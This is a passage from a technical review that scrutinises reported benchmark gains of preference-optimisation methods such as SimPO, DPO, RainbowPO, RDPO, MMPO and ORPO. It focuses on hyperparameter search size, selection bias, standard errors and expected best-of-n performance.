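Each of the four settings uses a different learning rate, and the target separation γ/β varies almost sevenfold across them. The γ values chosen for the two Mistral models are the highest and lowest in the search, so better values may lie outside that range. The hyperparameters are tuned separately for each starting model, as per-task tuning does for each task, so an average over the four settings applies to someone who repeats the search on each new model.

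Meng and colleagues also put serious effort into tuning the baselines. They suspected that earlier papers had underrated the importance of tuning and so reported weak baselines, and they searched the learning rate separately for every method. They tried 12 combinations for DPO (three values of β and four learning rates) and 48 for SimPO, four times as many. One rival method had a larger search than SimPO, with 64 combinations.

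That difference in search size gives SimPO a small advantage from luck. They describe no separate set of prompts for choosing configurations, so some selection bias is likely. If they ran every combination, and a method's configurations were all equally good and had independent errors, the larger search would add less than one point to SimPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2. Using the same prompts for every configuration makes the advantage smaller still. Their choice of sampling temperature for Llama-3-Base may have favoured DPO, because they picked the one that suited DPO and then used it for every method.

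### The gain in each setting

The table gives DPO's win rate, then SimPO's, with the gain in brackets.

| Setting | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 → 21.5 (+6.4) | 12.5 → 20.8 (+8.3) | 10.4 → 16.6 (+6.2) |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 → 32.1 (+5.3) | 24.9 → 34.8 (+9.9) | 16.3 → 21.0 (+4.7) |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 → 22.0 (+3.8) | 15.5 → 20.3 (+4.8) | 15.9 → 23.4 (+7.5) |
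| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 → 44.7 (+4.4) | 37.9 → 40.5 (+2.6) | 32.6 → 33.8 (+1.2) |
| Mean gain | +5.0 | +6.4 | +4.9 |
| Smallest gain | +3.8 | +2.6 | +1.2 |
| Largest gain | +6.4 | +9.9 | +7.5 |

The abstract's 6.4-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 is 1.4 points above the mean length-controlled gain, and its 7.5-point gain on Arena-Hard is 2.6 points above the mean. Each is the largest gain on its benchmark. Mistral-Base gained the 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, while Llama-3-Base gained the 7.5 on Arena-Hard and had the smallest length-controlled gain of the four models on AlpacaEval 2. No model achieved both gains, although the abstract might lead a reader to expect that one did.

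Still, the headline figure isn't especially aggressive, since Meng and colleagues could have used raw win rates and claimed "up to 9.9 points". An average gain of about 5 points over a tuned baseline is also respectable, and the abstract would have lost little by reporting it.

These scores are from 2024, when Meng and colleagues presented SimPO at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Much stronger models have since replaced all four starting models, so the win rates are now useful only for comparing the methods.

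The choice of prompts cannot explain most of the gains. The reported standard deviations of the raw win rates, which serve as standard errors, are between 1.0 and 1.4 points for DPO and SimPO. If the two models' errors are independent, each raw gain has a standard error of 1.6 to 2.0 points. The gain is about five standard errors on both Mistral models, three on Llama-3-Base, and only 1.3 on Llama-3-Instruct. On Arena-Hard, the 95% intervals for DPO and SimPO overlap heavily on Llama-3-Instruct but do not overlap in the other three settings.

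All four settings use the same 805 prompts, so averaging their gains may not reduce the error much. But even if the four errors were perfectly correlated, the mean raw gain of 6.4 points would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. That standard error doesn't include training randomness, and Meng and colleagues report no repeat runs with other seeds.

Other rival methods sometimes beat DPO. Against the best of eight rivals in each setting, SimPO's mean gain is 4.1 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 2.7 on Arena-Hard. This comparison is demanding because picking the best of eight results favors the rivals. On Arena-Hard with Mistral-Instruct, SimPO lost by 1.6 points to CPO, a variant that adds ordinary fine-tuning on the winning answers.

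SimPO's largest AlpacaEval 2 gain, on Mistral-Base, depends heavily on γ. Setting γ to 0 lowers SimPO's length-controlled win rate there from 21.5% to 16.8%, which reduces its gain over DPO from 6.4 points to 1.7. On Mistral-Instruct, where the chosen γ was already small, the gain drops only from 5.3 points to 4.1.

The abstract gives no gain for MT-Bench, the third benchmark in the main table. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO and SimPO have identical MT-Bench scores in all four settings. Meng and colleagues attribute this to MT-Bench's poor separation of models, which is plausible because it separated few pairs of models in Li and colleagues' study. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, SimPO did slightly better than DPO in two settings and 5 to 7 points worse in the other two, so a gain that holds across starting models may not hold across tasks.

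Meng and colleagues later reran the Llama-3-Instruct comparison, replacing PairRM with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to label the training pairs. DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, so better labels helped DPO more than switching to SimPO had. SimPO's rose to 53.7%, still 5.5 points ahead of DPO's, but the two methods' raw win rates were now equal at 47.5%. They conclude that differences between algorithms shrink when the starting model and the data are good.

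### A 12% gain that averages about one point

In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to make SimPO easier to tune. They divide the gap between the two average log-probabilities by the absolute value of their sum. This cancels β and leaves one margin, ξ, which they set from the distribution of gaps in the untrained model. Their most striking claim is a 12.0% relative improvement on Mistral-Instruct over *AlphaDPO* (2024), a SimPO variant that adapts the margin to each training pair.

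In points, the raw win rate rose from 32.6% to 36.5%, a gain of 3.9. This is the largest of eight differences between the two methods on AlpacaEval 2:

| Setting | Length-controlled gain over AlphaDPO | Raw gain over AlphaDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Instruct | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Mistral-Instruct | +0.9 | +3.9 |
| Llama3-Instruct v0.2 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Gemma2-Instruct | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| Mean | +0.6 | +1.4 |

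"v0.2" is the version with ArmoRM's labels, and Gemma 2 is a Google model with 9 billion parameters. On Mistral-Instruct, the length-controlled gain is only 0.9 points, a relative gain of 2.8%. Without Mistral-Instruct, the mean raw gain falls to 0.6 points. Fan and colleagues openly report the loss on Llama3-Instruct v0.2. With standard errors like those in the SimPO paper, a mean lead of 1.4 points or less could easily be noise. ξ-DPO's advantage over SimPO is more convincing, since it wins all eight comparisons and its mean length-controlled gain is 2.8 points.

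They present ease of tuning as the main benefit, but the evidence is mixed. The method is easy to tune only for someone who knows whether a strong or a weaker reward model labelled the data. Their rule sets ξ at the 95th percentile of the initial gaps for a strong reward model and at the 99.9th for a weaker one. Small departures from the right percentile lowered the win rate by about a point or less. But using the 99.9th percentile on Llama3-Instruct v0.2 cut the length-controlled win rate from 57.5% to 19.2%, which is below the untrained model's 24.0%. On Mistral-Instruct, the 95th percentile gave a raw win rate of 30.3%, turning the reported gain over AlphaDPO into a loss of 2.3 points.

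In the same table, SimPO's mean length-controlled gain over DPO is 4.8 points, close to the 5.0 in the original paper, but this mean depends heavily on Mistral-Instruct, where the gain is 9.9 points. The gains in the other three settings are 3.6, 3.7 and 2.0 points, and DPO has the higher raw win rate in all three.

DPO did especially badly on Mistral-Instruct, with a length-controlled win rate of 20.3%, compared with 26.8% in the SimPO paper. *AlphaDPO* lists the same 20.3%, and its other baseline figures for the two settings also match to the decimal, so Fan and colleagues probably reused them. The 6.5-point difference between the two DPO results is larger than the gain over DPO that the SimPO paper reported in that setting. Some of the difference may come from evaluation, because the papers' win rates for the untrained chat models also differ by about 2 points.

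### A 29-point rise with a 3-point gain inside it

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025), in *RainbowPO*, observe that every DPO variant claims to beat DPO and that fair comparisons are scarce. They sorted the changes in more than ten variants into seven components, tested them and combined three: division by length, a reference model blended with a SimPO-style margin, and a weight based on the model's uncertainty about each pair. In their list of contributions, though not in their abstract, they report that Llama3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.92% to 51.66%.

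That rise of 28.7 points is measured from the starting model, before any of the paper's preference training. Older methods produce most of it. After three passes through the training data, with extra tuning for the baselines, DPO reached 43.65% and SimPO 48.40%. DPO therefore gained 20.7 of the 28.7 points, SimPO scored 4.8 points higher than DPO, and RainbowPO scored 3.3 points higher than SimPO.

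RainbowPO's 3.3-point gain over the best rival depends on the length of training. After one pass, RainbowPO scored 48.08% and SimPO 47.96%, a difference of 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues argue that RainbowPO benefits from further passes while SimPO hardly does, which would be useful when preference data is scarce. The reported standard error of RainbowPO's length-controlled win rate is 0.8 points, so a lucky choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

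Selection is a more serious concern, because the researchers used win rates on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark behind the headline figure, to guide at least some of their choices in designing the method. They added one component at a time and searched for good hyperparameters at each step. They acknowledge that results on one model may not carry over to others.

The RainbowPO experiments overlap with the other two papers. All three trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, with ArmoRM choosing the winners. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 nevertheless differ considerably:

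| Results from | Starting model | DPO | SimPO | SimPO minus DPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 26.0 | 48.2 | 53.7 | +5.5 | SimPO itself |
| Zhao and colleagues, one pass | 22.9 | 38.0 | 48.0 | +10.0 | RainbowPO, 48.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, three passes | 22.9 | 43.7 | 48.4 | +4.8 | RainbowPO, 51.7 |
| Fan and colleagues | 24.0 | 51.9 | 55.6 | +3.7 | ξ-DPO, 57.5 |

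RainbowPO's best result is 2 points below the SimPO result that Meng and colleagues had already published, and slightly below the DPO result in Fan and colleagues' table. These gaps don't show that RainbowPO is worse than either method, because the papers differ in training and probably in evaluation. The same caution applies to any comparison of a new method's score with baseline scores from another paper. Only differences within one team's experiments come close to a fair comparison, and even those range here from 3.7 to 10.0 points for the same two methods.

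### How independent the settings are

SimPO beats DPO on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in all four settings. This is good evidence that the gain is broad, because a peculiarity of one starting model could not have produced it. The result also held up, at least for length-controlled win rates, when Zhao and colleagues trained both methods themselves. RainbowPO's evidence is narrower, however large the rise, because it covers a single model.

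The four settings have too much in common to treat as independent. It would therefore be wrong to calculate that, if SimPO and DPO were equally good, SimPO would lead in all four about one time in 16, or one time in 256 counting both benchmarks. All four settings use UltraFeedback prompts, the two Base settings train on the same pairs, and PairRM labelled the data for both Instruct settings. The same team tuned every method, and GPT-4 Turbo judged every answer. If GPT-4 Turbo's judgments favour some feature of SimPO's answers that users don't care about, all eight results would rise together. Answer length is one candidate, and a later section deals with it.

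Changing the judge tests that possibility better than adding a fifth starting model. Zhao and colleagues repeated their AlpacaEval 2 comparisons with Llama3-70B as the judge. SimPO's length-controlled lead over DPO was 6.5 points after one pass through the data, which supports the original finding, but only 0.8 points after three passes, compared with 4.8 under GPT-4 Turbo. With the new judge, RainbowPO led SimPO by 3.0 points after three passes, nearly the same as before, but trailed it by 0.6 after one pass.

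## DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO across a hyperparameter grid

Meng and colleagues searched up to 48 combinations of hyperparameters for SimPO and chose a different one for each starting model. Most users cannot run a search that large. Someone with time for three training runs needs to know how a method performs with ordinary configurations, which is hard to judge from its best result. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, compared DPO and SimPO with this user in mind. They trained each method with every configuration in a grid (a fixed list of values for each hyperparameter) and looked at the whole spread of results.

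### One model, two datasets and three grids

Ahrabian and colleagues started every run from a supervised fine-tuned version of Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model. They trained it on preference pairs from SafeRLHF and tested it on prompts from HH-RLHF, the Helpful and Harmless data that Zhang and Ranganath also used. Both datasets concern helpfulness and safety, but their examples come from different sources. The test therefore resembles a product release, where users ask for similar things in ways the training data did not cover.

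The judge is a small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. It scores every answer, and a model wins on a prompt if its answer gets the higher score. There were so many models to evaluate that the judge had to be one that needed little compute. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running the entire 256-GPU cluster for two weeks.

Besides DPO and SimPO, they tested a variant of their own, LN-DPO, which divides each of DPO's log-ratios by the length of the answer:

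loss = − average of log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − (β/|y⁻|) log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) )

Separating the terms in π from those in π₀ shows that LN-DPO uses the same average log-probabilities as SimPO and differs only in the margin. SimPO's margin is a constant γ, while LN-DPO's is β times the gap between the reference model's average log-probabilities for the two answers. If the reference model gives the winner the higher average, training has to push the pair further apart. If it gives the loser the higher average, the margin is negative and less separation is needed. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that this makes LN-DPO less sensitive to wrong labels, because the reference model is likely to rank a mislabelled pair in the opposite order to its label.

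| Method | Values in the grid | Combinations | Largest β ÷ smallest β |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| LN-DPO | β: 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| SimPO | β: 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5; γ: 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 24 | 2.5 |

The grid combined each method's own hyperparameter settings with the same learning rates and with either one or three passes through the data. SimPO had more of these settings, so it had almost five times as many runs as DPO.

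### Close at the peak, further apart below it

The usual comparison is between the methods' best runs. Each cell gives the percentage of prompts on which the row method beat the column method.

| | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 49.04 | 47.51 |
| LN-DPO | 49.47 | – | 46.43 |
| SimPO | 51.12 | 51.09 | – |

The two win rates for each pair of methods add up to between 97.5% and 98.6%. The remaining 1.4% to 2.5% are presumably ties, which don't count as wins here. If each tie counts as half a win, SimPO's win rate is 51.8% against DPO and 52.3% against LN-DPO, while LN-DPO and DPO are nearly even.

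DPO's best run won 60.7% of the time against the fine-tuned starting model. Ahrabian and colleagues report relative gains over that figure of 2.1% for LN-DPO and 5.0% for SimPO, which are 1.3 and 3.0 percentage points. SimPO's answers were also 23% shorter than DPO's, and its KL divergence was 21% lower, although it has no term tying it to the reference model. LN-DPO, which has such a term, had a KL divergence 26% lower than DPO's.

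Ahrabian and colleagues next compared each method's 75th-percentile run, the one that did better than three-quarters of that method's other runs. DPO beat SimPO only 44.33% of the time. If ties were as rare as before, SimPO won about 54% of the time, and its lead over DPO grew from 3.6 points between the best runs to about 10. The researchers attribute the change to a sharp drop in DPO's results below its best run. They found that many DPO runs did not learn anything beyond the starting model.

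The best of n randomly chosen configurations lies, on average, n/(n+1) of the way up the ranking of all configurations, so the 75th percentile approximates what a user would get from the best of three runs. On this evidence, such a user should prefer SimPO more strongly than someone who can search the whole grid.

### How the grids affect the comparison

With 24 combinations, SimPO has more chances than DPO to find a good configuration, but its peak is also more subject to selection bias. If every run were equally good and the errors were independent, SimPO's best run would exceed DPO's best by between half and four-fifths of a standard error. SimPO's peak is only 1.8 points above an even split, so the size of the search could account for much of that margin.

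Percentiles don't have this problem, because extra runs make the estimate of a percentile more precise without raising it on average. SimPO's larger lead at the 75th percentile therefore doesn't come from its larger search, which makes it more convincing than the lead at the peak.

DPO's β values span a factor of 50 and SimPO's a factor of 2.5, and this difference in width can make equally tolerant methods look unequally robust. Suppose two methods each have a win rate of 60% at their best β and lose 10 × d² points when β is off by a factor of 10 to the power d, so that a tenfold error lowers the win rate by 10 points. If one is tested on a 2.5-fold range centred on its best value and the other on a 50-fold range, the win rate at the edge of the range is 59.6% for the first and 52.8% for the second. A reader who saw only the two curves would wrongly conclude that the first method is more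 robust.

Something like this probably happened to DPO. Ahrabian and colleagues found that DPO did better at low values of β, though its results also varied more there, and they recommend 0.05 as a compromise. Two of the grid's five values, 0.3 and 0.5, are well above that and account for 40% of the DPO runs. If all of those runs were among the worst, the run at the 75th percentile of the full grid would be only at the 58th percentile without them. SimPO's grid, by contrast, benefits from earlier work because it lies mostly within the range that Meng and colleagues had already searched.

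Ahrabian and colleagues tried to choose the ranges fairly by widening each one until the results levelled off or became extremely variable. That rule is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that each method's range includes a similar share of poor settings. For SimPO, lower values of β did better on average, and the recommended values of 1.0 and 1.5 are the lowest in the grid, so the range may stop before the results get worse at the low end.

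A reasonable reply to this objection is that DPO users really are more likely to choose badly, because published advice on β for DPO ranges from 0.01 to 0.5, while the advice for SimPO is much narrower. On that reading, the 75th percentile measures how usable each method is with the advice available in 2024, not how sensitive each loss is to a wrong β. DPO's disadvantage should shrink for anyone who starts from the recommended 0.05.

 

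Ahrabian and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison uses one model, one pair of datasets and a reward model that was already dated when the paper appeared. They kept that reward model because a larger one would have required too much compute across so many runs. They also chose the fine-tuned starting model by its results on the test set, and they report no repeat runs with other seeds.

Ahrabian and colleagues suggest starting with SimPO, with β at 1.0 or 1.5 and γ near 1.2, and using LN-DPO when drifting from the reference model could damage other abilities. But even SimPO's best β differed between studies. Meng and colleagues had settled on 2.0 to 2.5, and Ahrabian and colleagues think the difference comes from the length of the answers in the training data.

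### The expected best of n tries

A percentile corresponds to one search budget. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to cover every budget at once, using only the results that researchers already have from their search. Sort the N measured results from worst to best and call them v₁ to v_N. A configuration picked at random does no better than vᵢ with probability i/N, so n independent picks all do no better than vᵢ with probability (i/N)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all of them do no better than the next result down leaves the probability that the best pick is exactly vᵢ. Weighting each result by this probability gives

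expected best of n = Σ vᵢ × [ (i/N)ⁿ − ((i−1)/N)ⁿ ]

where the sum runs over i from 1 to N. For n = 1 this is the plain mean. As n grows, it climbs towards the best result in the search.

Dodge and colleagues used it to compare two text classifiers, logistic regression and a neural network, after trying 50 random configurations of each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 tries, and the neural network had the higher expected accuracy for larger budgets. Reporting only the best of the 50 results would have made the neural network look like the better choice even for someone with time for only five runs.

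The formula allows the same configuration to come up twice, so it slightly understates what a user who never repeats a configuration would get. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that this estimate is biased, tends to be too low and gives poor confidence intervals. It also derived an unbiased alternative, which averages the best result over every possible set of n different configurations. But an unbiased estimate can be noisier. When Dodge and colleagues later tested three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better.

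Both versions assume that users pick at random from the searched values, whereas real users start from a recommended value. Both also use measured results, so the selection bias described earlier remains in the estimate.

### Five values for RDPO

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, published enough results to try the formula out. Their method, RDPO, uses preference data in which each answer also has a numerical rating. It subtracts a multiple of the rating gap inside the DPO loss:

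loss = − average of log σ( β × (DPO's log-ratio gap) − (β/β₁) × (rating gap) )

The rating gap sets a separate margin for each pair, so training has to separate the winner and loser further if the winner was rated much higher. The new hyperparameter β₁ controls how strongly the ratings affect training, and smaller values give them more influence. A related method, ML-RDPO, adds a squared penalty on the difference between the model's implied gap and the rating gap. A larger value of its hyperparameter V makes this penalty weaker.

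Viano and colleagues tried five values of each hyperparameter on Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, and measured win rates on AlpacaEval. The starting model's win rate was 15.11%.

| RDPO: β₁ | Win rate | ML-RDPO: V | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.68 | 1 | 2.43 |
| 1/10 | 23.38 | 1/10 | 17.68 |
| 1/40 | 17.83 | 1/50 | 19.07 |
| 1/100 | 16.04 | 1/100 | 23.45 |
| 1/125 | 15.17 | 1/200 | 19.59 |

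The table's caption gives the opponent as the reference model, which cannot be right, because the starting model is the reference model and would score about 50% against itself. Elsewhere in the paper, Viano and colleagues report AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, and the table's figures very likely come from the same comparison. A win rate of 23.38% against GPT-4 is a gain of 8.3 points over the starting model, whereas the same rate against the starting model would mean that training had made the model much worse.

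The expected best results follow from the five values:

| Random tries | RDPO, repeats allowed | RDPO, all different | ML-RDPO, repeats allowed | ML-RDPO, all different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 18.9 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 21.0 | 21.2 | 21.9 |
| 5 | 21.4 | 23.4 | 22.1 | 23.5 |

Trying one of the RDPO values at random gives an expected win rate of 16.8%, 1.7 points above the starting model. Two tries raise the expected gain to 3.8 points. The peak gain of 8.3 points is almost five times the expected gain from one random try.

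RDPO is slightly ahead with one try and ML-RDPO with two or more, because ML-RDPO does very badly at one value, V = 1, which a second try usually avoids. With repeats allowed, the differences are about a point or less, so they could be noise. Leaving V = 1 out of the grid would raise ML-RDPO's one-try figure from 16.4% to 19.9% without any change to the method, so the formula gives only a rough guide when applied to five hand-picked values.

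Chance in the selection of prompts probably doesn't explain RDPO's peak. The next-best value is 5.5 points lower, and the published standard errors are about 1.5 points, so the gap is nearly three standard errors of the difference even if the two results were independent. The published errors match the simple formula for 805 prompts, so they don't include variation between training runs.

The choice of configuration is a bigger problem. Viano and colleagues picked β₁ and V by their win rates on AlpacaEval, which is also one of the two benchmarks in their main comparison. For Zephyr-7B, tuning and testing therefore used the same model and benchmark. They tried five RDPO configurations on that benchmark but only one for DPO, which stayed at β = 0.1 with the same learning rate.

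They then kept the chosen values for two other starting models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and tested all three models on Arena-Hard as well. RDPO came first in three of the six comparisons and second or third in the others. The Arena-Hard results on the two new models are the best evidence in the paper, because neither those models nor the Arena-Hard prompts had influenced the choice of β₁. These results suggest that one configuration can work for several models of similar size.

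The β₁ value chosen on Zephyr-7B does not suit much smaller models. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the best β₁ was 0.005, which is one-twentieth of that value and below all five values in the original search. Viano and colleagues also retuned the baselines for the smaller model, because the best hyperparameters for every method could be very different from those for the larger models. Their theory doesn't explain the effect of model size.

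The theory predicts that β₁ should change with the data. In their analysis, the right value is β times the error in the ratings, divided by the error that DPO would make from the preferences alone. β₁ should therefore be larger when the ratings are noisier, and also when the dataset is larger, because DPO's error then shrinks. Their experiments fit the prediction about noise. When they swapped the ratings of winner and loser in up to 30% of the training pairs, RDPO with β₁ = 1/10 got only slightly worse, while RDPO with β₁ = 1/40 got worse quickly. So although they describe β₁ as easy to tune, a user with a new dataset has good reason to tune it again.

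### MMPO and the flat curve

*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025) mainly claims that its method, MMPO, has low sensitivity to hyperparameters. Najafi and Fyshe trained four starting models, with between 135 million and 8 billion parameters, using MMPO, DPO and SimPO with β at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5. After each of five passes through the data, they compared the trained model with its starting model on AlpacaEval 2 prompts and averaged the length-controlled win rates from two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They also measured average accuracy on ten general tests of knowledge and reasoning to check for damage from preference training.

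The table gives each method's highest win rate at any β and any pass, with the general accuracy of the same model.

| Starting model | MMPO win rate | DPO win rate | MMPO accuracy | DPO accuracy | DPO learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 68.1 | 16.3 | 34.1 | 32.8 | 0.0005 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 67.5 | 71.8 | 36.5 | 35.0 | 0.00005 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 67.3 | 51.5 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 0.0005 |
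| Llama3-8B | 63.4 | 64.5 | 54.8 | 57.4 | 0.00001 |

On Llama3-8B, DPO with β = 0.01 has the higher peak, 64.5% against 63.4%. It also has the highest win rate in the study, 71.8% on SmolLM2-360M, but that was after one pass, and by the fifth it had fallen to 53.2%. On Llama3.2-1B, DPO with β = 0.01 fell from 44.7% to 11.8%. MMPO's results on the smaller models varied little across the three values of β.

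The general tests only partly support Najafi and Fyshe's conclusion that MMPO better preserves the model's abilities. At its best win rate, DPO is 0.2 to 1.5 points less accurate than MMPO on the three smaller models, but 2.6 points more accurate on Llama3-8B. Najafi and Fyshe do find that, after three training passes, DPO damages Llama3-8B more than MMPO with β = 0.01 does.

MMPO's flat curve has a fairly simple explanation in its formula. The method gives each answer a score, s = log π(y|x) + R. The quantity R starts as β log π₀(y|x) plus a constant, which is larger for the winner. MMPO then rescales R within each batch of pairs so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Training minimizes

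loss = − log( exp(s⁺) + exp(s⁻) ) − log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the winner and the loser. Take a 200-token answer whose tokens have an average log-probability of −1 under the reference model. With β = 0.5, the reference term is −100, and with β = 0.01 it is −2. After rescaling, R lies between 0 and 1 in both cases, while log π(y|x) is still around −200. Changing β can therefore shift an answer's score by at most 1. In DPO, the same change in β multiplies the whole preference signal by 50.

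Testing both methods at β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5 is not an even comparison, because the same change in β affects DPO drastically and MMPO only slightly. Najafi and Fyshe credit the rescaling with much of MMPO's stability. A method without a sensitive β could still be a real convenience, provided another hyperparameter doesn't need careful tuning instead, as the margin does in ξ-DPO. There is some evidence that MMPO avoids this problem. Of the 11 values tried for the winner's constant, 0.9 was best for all four models, and the same learning rate was best for three of the four. However, MMPO is sensitive to the length of training. On Llama3.2-1B it reached 62% to 67% within two passes and dropped to between 51% and 54% by the fifth.

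DPO's poor results may be due more to its learning rate than to β. DPO did badly on the two models where its learning rate was 0.0005, the highest value in the search, and had the higher peak on the two where the rate was 10 or 50 times lower. Najafi and Fyshe chose the learning rates by ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, not by win rate. Four models are too few to confirm this explanation, but too high a learning rate could make DPO look unstable at any β.

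A fair test of sensitivity needs hyperparameter ranges that have comparable effects. Researchers could choose a range for each method that changes the trained model's KL divergence by a similar amount. They could also widen every range until the win rate falls at both ends, then report the width of the good region, for example as the factor by which β can change before the win rate drops 2 points below its peak. Either approach would have to include the learning rate, since the values of β that work well can depend on it.

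SimPO's results in the MMPO study show how badly a method can do when it is tuned over an unsuitable range. SimPO did worse than DPO throughout, and Najafi and Fyshe report that they could not reproduce its published advantage. Their formula for SimPO omits the division by answer length, and Meng and colleagues also found SimPO worse than DPO without that division. If Najafi and Fyshe's code did divide by length, the largest β they tried, 0.5, was only half the smallest in Ahrabian and colleagues' grid and a quarter of the smallest that Meng and colleagues ended up using.

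## Direct alignment algorithms given the same tuning

A good method can look weak if its inventors trained it with a poor recipe. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his course on the subject that the DPO paper came out in May 2023, but that it took people until about the autumn to find data and settings that made it work. A comparison made that summer would have depended as much on the recipe as on the loss.

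*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) compares eight direct alignment algorithms while trying to remove differences in tuning between them. "Direct alignment algorithms" is Lambert's term for DPO and other methods that learn from a fixed set of preference pairs. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 covers chat, summarizing and mathematics.

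### Two methods with a different recipe

DPO normally starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. ORPO and ASFT skip that stage and train the pretrained model once, with a loss that adds a fine-tuning term to a preference term. Neither has DPO's β. Comparing published ORPO with DPO therefore varies three things at once: the preference loss, the order of training, and whether anyone tuned the strength of the preference signal.

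Let p(y) be the model's typical probability per token for answer y, meaning the exponential of its average log-probability. The log-odds of the answer are r(y) = log( p(y)/(1 − p(y)) ). The two losses are then

ORPO loss = − average of [ log p(y⁺) + λ log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ) ]

ASFT loss = − average of [ log p(y⁺) + λ log σ( r(y⁺) ) + λ log σ( −r(y⁻) ) ]

In both ORPO and ASFT, the first term of the loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the winning answer, and λ sets the weight of the preference term. ORPO's preference term is pairwise because it depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. ASFT's is pointwise because it rewards a high score for the winner and a low score for the loser without comparing them.

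### Separating the stages

Gorbatovski and colleagues first split the training into two stages. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the winning answers in UltraFeedback, then trained it on the preference pairs with only the preference part of each loss. Because both stages used the same dataset, the extra stage added no new information.

| Recipe | ORPO, AlpacaEval 2 | ASFT, AlpacaEval 2 | ORPO, Arena-Hard | ASFT, Arena-Hard |
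|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one stage | 14.8 | 14.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then the full original loss | 13.4 | 11.4 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then the preference part alone | 24.1 | 16.4 | 15.3 | 10.6 |

Starting from the same fine-tuned model, DPO scored 23.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 17.5 on Arena-Hard. ORPO's 8.6-point deficit on AlpacaEval 2 became a 0.7-point lead, which is within the noise because the standard errors are 0.6 to 0.8 points. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled.

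The middle row shows that an earlier fine-tuning stage didn't help when the second stage still contained the fine-tuning term, so the benefit came from separating fine-tuning from preference training. A larger hyperparameter search doesn't explain the benefit, because the one-stage recipe had up to 24 combinations and the separated one had three. However, the best λ for the one-stage recipe was 1, the largest value tried. A larger λ would have given the preference part more weight and might have narrowed the gap.

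The extra stage requires little data. In a separate test on UltraChat, a public set of dialogues, fine-tuning on 10% of the data gave nearly the same final quality as using all of it. In one example, increasing the share from 3% to 5% more than doubled the final AlpacaEval 2 win rate, a much larger effect than swapping one tuned algorithm for another.

### Adding β

The second repair multiplies each log-odds score by β:

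ORPO preference loss = − average of log σ( β r(y⁺) − β r(y⁻) )

ASFT preference loss = − average of [ log σ( β r(y⁺) ) + log σ( −β r(y⁻) ) ]

Setting β = 1 gives the original preference terms. If the model gives the tokens of both answers a typical probability of 0.2, ASFT with β = 1 pushes the winner's log-odds up four times as hard as it pushes the loser's down, so the model mostly learns to imitate winners. As β approaches zero, the two pushes become equal, and Gorbatovski and colleagues prove that ASFT's update then points in the same direction as ORPO's. With a small β, ORPO's push also weakens more slowly once the model ranks a pair correctly. When the winner's log-odds exceed the loser's by 2, the push is still 90% as strong as at a tie if β = 0.1, but only 24% as strong if β = 1.

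| Setting | ORPO, β = 1 | ORPO, best β | ASFT, β = 1 | ASFT, best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 24.8 | 28.3 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit TL;DR | 83.2 | 90.2 | 43.8 | 87.2 |

On AlpacaEval 2, ORPO gains 3.46 points and ASFT gains 8.27. In the abstract of a 2025 workshop version of their paper, Gorbatovski and colleagues credit both gains to separate fine-tuning and β together, and say the modified methods match DPO. But the full text measures both gains from a model that had already been through the separate fine-tuning stage, so they reflect the effect of β alone. ASFT also remains 6 points below DPO in that setting, so only ORPO matches it.

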